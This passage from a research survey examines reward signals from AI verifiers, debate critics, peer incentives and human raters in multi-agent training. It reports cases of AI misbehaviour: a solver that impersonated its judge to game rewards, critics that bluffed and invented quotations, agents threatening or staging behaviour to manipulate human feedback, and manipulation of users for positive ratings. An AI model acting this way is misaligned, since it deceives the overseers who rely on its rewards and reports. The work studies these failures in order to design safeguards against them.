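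Suppose the criteria for a medical question give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines and −4 for stating a wrong dose. A response that advises urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. If the verifier misses the wrong dose, it earns 5/8 = 0.625.

This saves a lot of labour. One of Plesner and colleagues' training runs produces about 96,000 responses, which one of their verifiers would grade in roughly 14 hours on a single processor. Each response has about 12 criteria, so a person who spent ten seconds on each criterion would need more than 3,000 hours.

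### How training magnifies a critic's errors

A critic can do much more damage in training than its initial error rate suggests, because agents learn to produce the kind of work it misjudges. Suppose a critic accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but 80% of wrong answers that contain the sentence "I have double-checked this result". If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the sentence, the critic accepts about 11% of wrong answers overall. But answers with the sentence are rewarded more often, so the agent learns to include it. Once every answer contains it, the same critic accepts 80% of wrong answers.

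*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. The judge's votes were the only reward. The researchers hid the answer key from both models and used it to track accuracy.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. The solver had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's evaluations became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

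The solver exploited the judge even faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the format that human raters often use. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this kind of exploitation spreads easily because a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical method works only on some.

### Evidence that an inexpensive verifier can be enough

Plesner and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They screened 52 language models as possible verifiers, using medical, legal and financial questions that came with weighted criteria. They kept 12 and compared their verdicts with those of three leading models, used as reference judges. They then trained small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each with one verifier, and had the reference judges score the trained models on other questions.

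A verifier whose grades matched the reference judges' more closely didn't always produce a better model. On the medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but the largest model being trained scored 0.37 with GPT oss 20B as its verifier and 0.46 with Grok 4.20. It scored 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive verifier. Averaged over all three subjects, training with Gemma gave 95% of the improvement achieved with the best verifier, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the reference judges' would have.

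Some verifiers made the trainee worse. The smallest trainee ended well below its starting score with a verifier whose agreement was only 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 8-billion-parameter model also ended below its starting score when its verifier was a copy of the same model. That verifier's agreement on the harder medical questions was about 0.76, the same as Gemma's, so agreement is not a reliable way to distinguish a good verifier from a harmful one.

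Training might tolerate some errors because it compares eight responses to the same question, so a verifier that is equally generous to all eight causes no harm. Random mistakes also tend to average out. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on coding tasks, in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards lowered the results by only about a point. But a consistent preference for a feature unrelated to quality doesn't average out, and Kenton and colleagues' solver exploited this kind of error.

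The study wasn't designed to detect such exploitation. Its reference judges are also language models, and the study used them both to measure the verifiers' agreement and to score the trained models. If the judges shared a verifier's weakness, a model that exploited it would appear to have improved. Two human experts checked 50 of one reference judge's verdicts and found no mistakes, but this check can't rule out problems that appear only after training.

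The runs were also short, at about 100 steps, used one family of small models, and had no controlled repeats. The researchers chose Gemma as their recommended verifier after seeing the results. The two studies may be compatible, because Kenton and colleagues' solver also improved at first. Someone who stopped at the peak would have concluded that the judge was good enough, but without an answer key they would not have known when to stop.

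### Debate as a game

Irving and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2018, which is to help the judge by adding an agent with the opposite interest. In debate, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it, two copies of a model defend different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Kenton and colleagues used a version with a generator and a critic:

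1. The generator reads the question, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. In a longer version, the generator then replies.
3. The judge reads the question and everything the agents wrote for it, but not their private reasoning, and votes on whether the generator's answer is correct.
4. If the share of votes for the generator is $r$, the generator's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1 - r$.

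With six votes out of eight, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the agents can't both gain by going easy on each other.

Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a proof has forty steps and one of them is false. A judge with little time can't check all forty, but can check the one the critic points out. The generator then does best by writing a proof without false steps. This reasoning fails if the judge can't tell a real objection from an invented one, or if the solution is so tangled that no single step looks wrong.

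Debate combines feedback from agents and people more closely than most of the methods so far. An agent's critique goes to the judge and affects the other agent's learning only through the verdict, whereas in the earlier methods an agent usually received the critique and used it to revise its work. When the judge is a person, they decide the reward after considering the agents' objections.

### Do human judges become more accurate?

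Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate written by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which might be the wrong one.

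The table shows the percentage of correct choices, including results for AI judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8 | 91.3 |
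| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate helped people, unlike the single adviser, but the human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. By the end, it was about nine percentage points ahead of the group with an adviser.

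Combining people's judgements in weighted votes raised accuracy to 65.3%, whereas group discussion after the debate barely changed it. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. A training program could give more weight to confident verdicts, but this would discard most of the participants' work.

An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised human accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

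### Weaker models as judges

People can't judge every episode of a long training run, so a model would often have to judge instead. In Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy but significantly reduced that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model. However, the stronger models could already answer most of the questions without debate, so these tests provide little evidence about how debate affects judges that need help.

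*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on harder tasks (programming problems and visual logic puzzles). It paired five strong models with weaker judges and compared debate with a presentation by the solver alone. Judges were scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings under the main instructions, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

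The gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. This is the more useful improvement for training, since accepting a wrong answer teaches an agent to repeat it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the two where debate didn't help, so it can't show which condition matters more.

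Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further exchanges added nothing measurable. If this also holds for people, a human judge could read one critique instead of a whole debate.

These experiments tested finished models, but Kenton and colleagues also trained the generator and critic against each other, using the same weak judge that their solver had fooled when it worked alone. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the generator kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key.

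The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the judge rejected the generator's answer, so by late training it rarely conceded. In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff and to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness, but the replies also became more aggressive.

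### Critiques that help people find faults

A critic can also help human raters without any contest, by giving them a list of possible faults to read before they rate a summary or a program. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code. Critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so raters had to check each objection or risk marking down good work. The 2022 research also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise, so more capable critics may not make the rater's job easier.

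Help from AI doesn't automatically improve human judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people who have already seen an answer from a system they know is usually right.

The same kind of help could improve people's comparisons of teams. Someone comparing two recordings of the storeroom robots might miss the robot standing in the doorway, and a critic could point it out. But the studies of assisted judgement discussed here all used text, where a rater can reread the disputed passage. Checking a claim about several moving agents would take longer.

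### Persuading instead of informing

An agent that earns reward for winning a judge's vote may learn to persuade rather than to inform. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues in text conversations. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further.

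The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. If debate judges respond in the same way, agents could get more reward by making more claims, whether or not the claims are true.

One reply is that these listeners, like people with a single adviser, heard only one side, whereas an opponent in a debate can challenge false claims. The comparison between debate and a single adviser supports this, as does Kenton and colleagues' training experiment. However, the critic in that experiment needed a limit of 50 to 150 words, because without one it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem.

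Limits on AI's messages also worked with human listeners. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* describes these limits as a safeguard that AI companies and regulators could adopt. They reduced the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but they don't make the remaining claims true, and short critiques may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

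Another reply is that the truth is easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments and found that AI persuaded more often when it argued for the correct answer. On one measure, this advantage was about 17 percentage points for people who started 90% confident, but about 1 point for those who started 50% confident. That is discouraging for oversight, because people need a critic's help most when they are unsure. By contrast, less confident judges improved slightly more in Carro and colleagues' debates, but the difference could easily be chance.

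*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, which should favour honest argument. But their arguments against those beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality, and models tended to choose the side the judge already favoured.

Persuasion also fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to help in training, because a judge's verdict becomes a reward immediately, and the agent keeps what it learned after the judge has changed their mind.

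A more direct remedy is to reward the critic only when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with their AI judge, and the critic improved slowly. A critic trained only to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, so convincing the judge seems harder than spotting mistakes. This reward also requires someone to already know the correct verdict, but people use critics largely because they don't know it.

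## Using both signals at once: weighting, conflict and manipulation

A debate critic sends its objections to a person, who then decides the reward. An agent could also receive feedback directly from both peers and people, and training would need a rule for how much each source counts. An incentive serves the giver's goals, so a peer's incentive can outweigh the reward from a person who wants something else. Advice is evidence about which action is best, so a program can weight it by how often each adviser is right.

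### One reward with three parts

Yang and colleagues add incentives to the environment reward, and a person's feedback can enter the same sum. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) gives that feedback a weight, $\beta$. Agent $j$'s reward is then

$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} g_{i \to j} + \beta h_j,$$

where $g_{i \to j}$ is the incentive from agent $i$ and $h_j$ is the person's feedback.

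The two-player Escape Room shows what can happen when the signals disagree. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and lets the other gain 10 at the door. Suppose that, unlike in LIO, the giver loses the full value of its gift, and that the agent at the door gives only if its partner pulls the lever. The table lists the human term $\beta h$ for pulling the lever and the smallest gift that makes pulling worthwhile.

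| Human term for pulling | Gift needed | What the agent at the door keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just above 1 | Almost 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | None | 10 |
| Penalty of 5 | Just above 6 | Almost 4 |
| Penalty of 9 or more | At least 10 | Nothing |

Any bonus above 1 makes the gift unnecessary. A penalty of $p$ raises the required gift to just above $1 + p$. The giver still profits as long as $p$ is below 9, so the agents do what the person objected to.

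This may be acceptable if the penalty measures the harm correctly. If pulling the lever does 5 units of damage and earns the agents 9, pulling it is worthwhile overall, though the gift goes to the lever-puller rather than to whoever suffers the damage. But if the person meant "never do this", the formula is wrong, because it lets a large enough reward outweigh the prohibition.

Larger groups can offer larger combined gifts. With three agents at the door, each gaining 10, a penalty would have to reach 29 to remain effective against their combined gifts. If giving doesn't reduce the giver's own reward, only a cap on the size of gifts protects the human term. *PIMbot* (2023) shows how an agent can exploit a channel without such a cap by sending fake incentives so large that they swamp everything else in the receiver's reward, and they would swamp a human term too.

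### Weights that go out of date

$\beta$ must be set sensibly even when the agents are honest, and the right value in one game can be wrong in another. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian et al., 2013) tried several sizes for the reward that represents a human trainer's "right" or "wrong". The best size was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in the road-crossing game Frogger.

The balance can also shift during training. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, LIO agents that had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did worse when the payoffs were rescaled, even though the dilemma stayed the same. According to the paper, such shifts can occur when human evaluators change their feedback.

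Its remedy is for agents to exchange differences in reward. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to a neighbour, which replies with its own average reward minus that number. The first agent adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the reply from its own. If a defector gets 0 and its victim averages −3, the reply is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0. The reply scales with the payoffs, so it doesn't need retuning if they are all multiplied by ten.

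But this exchange could redirect human feedback. Suppose a person gives one agent a bonus of 5, and its neighbour's current and average rewards are both 0. The reply is −5, so the praised agent ends up with 0 and its neighbour with 5. Designers could avoid this by adding the human feedback after the exchange.

### Feedback that gifts cannot offset

Another option is to treat the person's objection as a constraint. The agent still maximises its environment reward and gifts, but it may do what the person objects to in at most a share $d$ of episodes. A common way to enforce such a limit is to adjust the penalty during training:

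$$p \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; p + \alpha\,(v - d)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the share of recent episodes in which the agent broke the rule, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is zero and the agent at the door offers a gift of 6. Its partner pulls the lever while the penalty is below 5, but each pull raises the penalty until the partner no longer gains by pulling. If the offer rises to 8, the penalty climbs past 7, so gifts can only delay compliance. A designer who can identify the forbidden action exactly could instead remove it from the agent's options.

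The drawback is that the group can't override a mistaken objection. If the person wrongly forbids the lever, the agents lose a total of 9 in every episode, whereas with a penalty of 2 they would still have gained by using it. In *M³HF*, the program instead reduces a comment's weight when the task reward falls, so an objection can lose influence without any agent incurring a penalty.

Constraints can also have gaps. If the rule covers only one agent, the others can reward a different agent for taking the forbidden action. If a network trained on human labels decides what breaks the rule, gifts give agents an incentive to look for its mistakes. Constraints therefore seem best suited to a few clearly defined actions, with a weighted term for preferences that people would be willing to trade off.

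### Combining advice by reliability

Griffith and colleagues avoided choosing a reward for each label by treating labels as evidence about the best action. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer's labels are correct with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

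With $C = 0.9$, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.9 and two give about 0.99. Advise then multiplies the resulting policy $\pi_F$ by the agent's own policy $\pi_R$ and rescales the product to sum to 1. Suppose an agent with two options prefers A with probability 0.7, but the trainer's feedback gives B a probability of 0.9. The products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B, so after rescaling the agent chooses B with probability 0.79.

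With frequent and correct feedback, Advise improved on a learner without feedback by 0.77 of the maximum possible reward in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Adding the feedback to the reward instead gave improvements of 0.54 and 0.11. When feedback in Pac-Man was less frequent and less accurate, adding it to the reward did slightly better than Advise. A program supplied the feedback in these tests, but *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that later work validated Advise with human trainers.

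Advise keeps human feedback out of the reward, but gifts can still outweigh that feedback because they influence the agent's own policy. If gifts have made an agent 99.9% sure that it should pull the lever, one objection from a trainer who is right 90% of the time lowers this only to about 99.1%. The agent would need four objections before it preferred staying put.

The formula extends naturally to several advisers. When there are two options, each adviser multiplies the odds in favour of its choice by $C/(1-C)$. A person who is right 90% of the time contributes odds of 9 to 1. A peer that is right 60% of the time contributes only 1.5 to 1, but agreement adds up quickly:

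$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6, \qquad 1.5^6 \approx 11.4.$$

It takes six peers who disagree with the person to override them. The combined advice then favours the peers' choice with a probability of 56%, which is correct if all seven advisers make their mistakes independently.

### Why six copies are not six opinions

Copies of one model break this condition because they have the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all six always give the same answer, they provide only as much evidence as one adviser. The odds are then 9 to 1.5, and the person's choice has an 86% chance of being right.

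Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to one another. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is approximately

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 in the main test, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

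At the same correlation, six peers would count as about two votes, giving odds of roughly 2.3 to 1, far below the person's 9 to 1. No number of peers would count as more than 2.6 votes. This calculation is rough because the formula measures how much information an average contains and was not designed for use inside Advise. The correlation might also be different for advice in a game.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

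People share mistakes too, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions.

### Finding out who is reliable

Advise needs to know $C$ in advance. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it for each of several trainers while the agent learns:

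1. The program takes the agent's own policy as a first guess about the best actions and assumes that each trainer is right about 90% of the time.
2. It checks each trainer's labels against the guess. If the program is 80% sure that an action is best, a "right" label counts as 0.8 of a correct label and 0.2 of an incorrect one.
3. It updates its guess about the best actions, giving more weight to the trainers who now seem more reliable, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

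In Pac-Man, agents that assumed a trainer was right 80% of the time learned poorly when the trainer's true accuracy was different. Agents that estimated the accuracy learned well whether it was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. When it was 80%, however, the agents that assumed 80% did better than those that estimated it.

A trainer who is usually wrong can be helpful because the agent can reverse the advice, but one who is right exactly half the time is useless. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) notes that a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, once the agent knows this.

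Erskine and colleagues also have the agent ask about the actions it is least sure of. In a simulation of insulin treatment, five trainers gave correct feedback between 30% and 90% of the time. One virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range for 60.6% of training without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6% with feedback on the uncertain ones. The comparison shows the value of asking about uncertain actions, but doesn't isolate the effect of estimating the trainers' reliability. All the trainers were simulated, and each simulation trained a single agent.

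Estimates of reliability can be badly wrong when advisers share their mistakes. If six copies of a model agree and a person disagrees, a method that relies on agreement will rate the copies as reliable and the person as unreliable. In Kohli's main test, a standard method of this kind scored 70.7%, below the simple majority's 72.0%. Erskine and colleagues' method is partly protected because its first guess comes from the agent's experience of the task. But if that experience includes peers' gifts, they can distort the guess. It would be safer to count all copies of a model as one adviser and to measure every adviser's reliability on questions with known answers.

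The same approach can combine different kinds of human feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, estimate a single reward function $R$ from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. Each type $m$ has its own formula for how likely the feedback $D_m$ would be if $R$ were the true reward, and the method combines them as

$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R) \prod_m p(D_m \mid R).$$

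Nobody has to choose weights for the four types of feedback, but the formulas still make assumptions about how noisy each type is. In two grid worlds, the researchers corrupted one type at a time. When comparisons, ratings or stop signals were faulty, agents that used only the faulty type kept between 22% and 79% of their normal performance, while those that used all four types kept at least 90%. When demonstrations were faulty, agents that used all four types kept only 38% and 50%. These experiments also used single agents and simulated feedback.

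A peer's comparisons or critiques could enter this formula as a fifth type, provided that the peer is trying to judge what people want. Incentives don't fit, because they reflect what the giver wants. If they were treated as evidence about human preferences, agents could influence the reward function itself by giving each other incentives.

### Changing what another agent learns about people

Agents may also try to influence the human feedback. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, point out that an agent can benefit from this even when the feedback trains a different agent. If an assistant learns its goal from a person, a rival can change the assistant's behaviour by influencing what the person says or does.

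Their example has two teams, each with one person and one AI assistant, that make two types of vaccine. Person $j$ values the result at

$$\theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of each type and $\theta_j$ is between 0 and 1. Only the person knows $\theta_j$. Each person states which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the other team's person cooperates. That person's best response is to give in and hide their real preference, so their own assistant never learns it.

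Ward and colleagues propose a remedy called the shared value prior, which is to build assistants that assume people want similar things. In the example, the assistants assume that the two people's values of $\theta$ differ by less than 1/18. Fifty of each type is worth 50 to anyone, while 90 of type 1 is worth $90\theta$, which is more than 50 only if $\theta$ is above 5/9. If the two people prefer different types, one value is above 1/2 and the other is below it. Both values are then within 1/18 of 1/2, so neither person would prefer 90 of one type to 50 of each. For instance, with values of 0.52 and 0.48, 90 of the preferred type is worth only 46.8 to each person.

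An honest answer from the other team's person therefore helps the first assistant work out what its own person wants. Threatening that person would make the answer uninformative, so the assistant does better by listening.

The protection has limits, and Ward and colleagues list several of them. The assumption may be false. An assistant might interrogate people to extract information, or it might gain more from controlling someone than from listening to them. It also has less reason to listen as it becomes more certain of its goal. Readers of the informal version of *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* also raised this last point and called the protection temporary. In reply, Ward suggested ways to keep assistants uncertain for longer, such as modelling preferences that change over time. Another reader noted that with many people to learn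 from, an assistant could listen to some and manipulate the rest.

The informal version also contains a theorem that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which people it pushes into which behaviour, an observer can learn nothing about the person's preferences from what they do. This holds even when no manipulation occurs, as long as the observer can't rule it out.

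This work is theoretical and includes no training experiments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives evidence for the single-agent version of the problem. It describes language models that manipulate users into giving positive feedback that doesn't reflect the users' interests. Human raters can also distort feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to sway the combined result, and proposes a way to combine labels that resists this without paying raters to be honest.

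Incentives between agents would make manipulation easier, because an agent wouldn't have to deceive or threaten anyone. One storeroom robot could offer another incentives to work hard whenever a person is reviewing the recordings, then stop once the reward model has learned to give high scores. The person's labels would be honest, but they would describe behaviour that lasted only as long as the incentives.

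### A test of the combination

No published method appears to train agents on both peer incentives and human preference labels. The multi-agent preference methods that Mu and colleagues cite, such as O-MAPL and DPM, don't use peer incentives, and LIO doesn't use human labels.

The closest work on the human side is probably by Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* They trained agents in the Harvest orchard on a reward model that learned from comparisons of whole episodes. A script preferred the episode with the better score for a social goal, such as sustainability, peace or equality. They calculate equality among $N$ agents with total rewards $R_i$ as

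$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}.$$

Two agents with rewards of 10 and 0 score 0.5, and two with 4 each score 1. In one version, the reward model receives each agent's limited view separately, and every agent in the preferred episode, even a greedy one, counts as better than every agent in the other. Even so, agents learned restraint when apples were scarce, and their behaviour matched the chosen goals better than that of agents trained on ordinary rewards. Caftory and colleagues call this a proof of concept because they tested only one environment.

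An experiment on the combination would need four conditions:

| Condition | Reward that agents learn from |
|---|---|
| Neither | Environment |
| Incentives only | Environment + incentives |
| Labels only | Environment + human term |
| Both | Environment + incentives + human term |

Cleanup would be a suitable game because LIO already works there and people can easily see who is cleaning the river. Researchers could ask raters to prefer teams that collect plenty of apples and take turns cleaning. Taking turns would conflict with the fixed roles that LIO agents settled into.

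The raters should be real people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that testing with people is essential, citing evidence that methods can perform differently with simulated and human teachers. Every run could use the same number of comparisons, say 800. People would label recordings in all four conditions without knowing which condition each came from, and the program would ignore the labels in the first two. At 15 seconds per comparison, each run would take a little over three hours to label, and 20 runs, five per condition, would take about 67 hours.

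The conditions should also have equal amounts of training and tuning. LIO plays two episodes for each update, so the conditions should be matched by number of episodes rather than updates. The combined condition has more weights to tune, and the extra tuning alone could give it an advantage.

Suppose new raters score the final teams at 40 with neither signal, 70 with incentives alone, 60 with labels alone and 85 with both. Incentives add 30 points and labels add 20, so if the effects were independent, teams with both would score 90. The score of 85 would mean that the signals partly overlap but that using both is still best. If teams with both scored 65 instead, adding labels to incentives would have made them worse.

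Researchers should also record every gift. If agents mostly give gifts for behaviour that raters marked down, they are using the gifts to offset the human term in the reward, as in the Escape Room. To check for staged behaviour, the program could turn off gifts in a random subset of the episodes it records for raters. If raters consistently prefer the recordings with gifts, the reward model may be learning to give high scores to behaviour that will disappear when the gifts stop.
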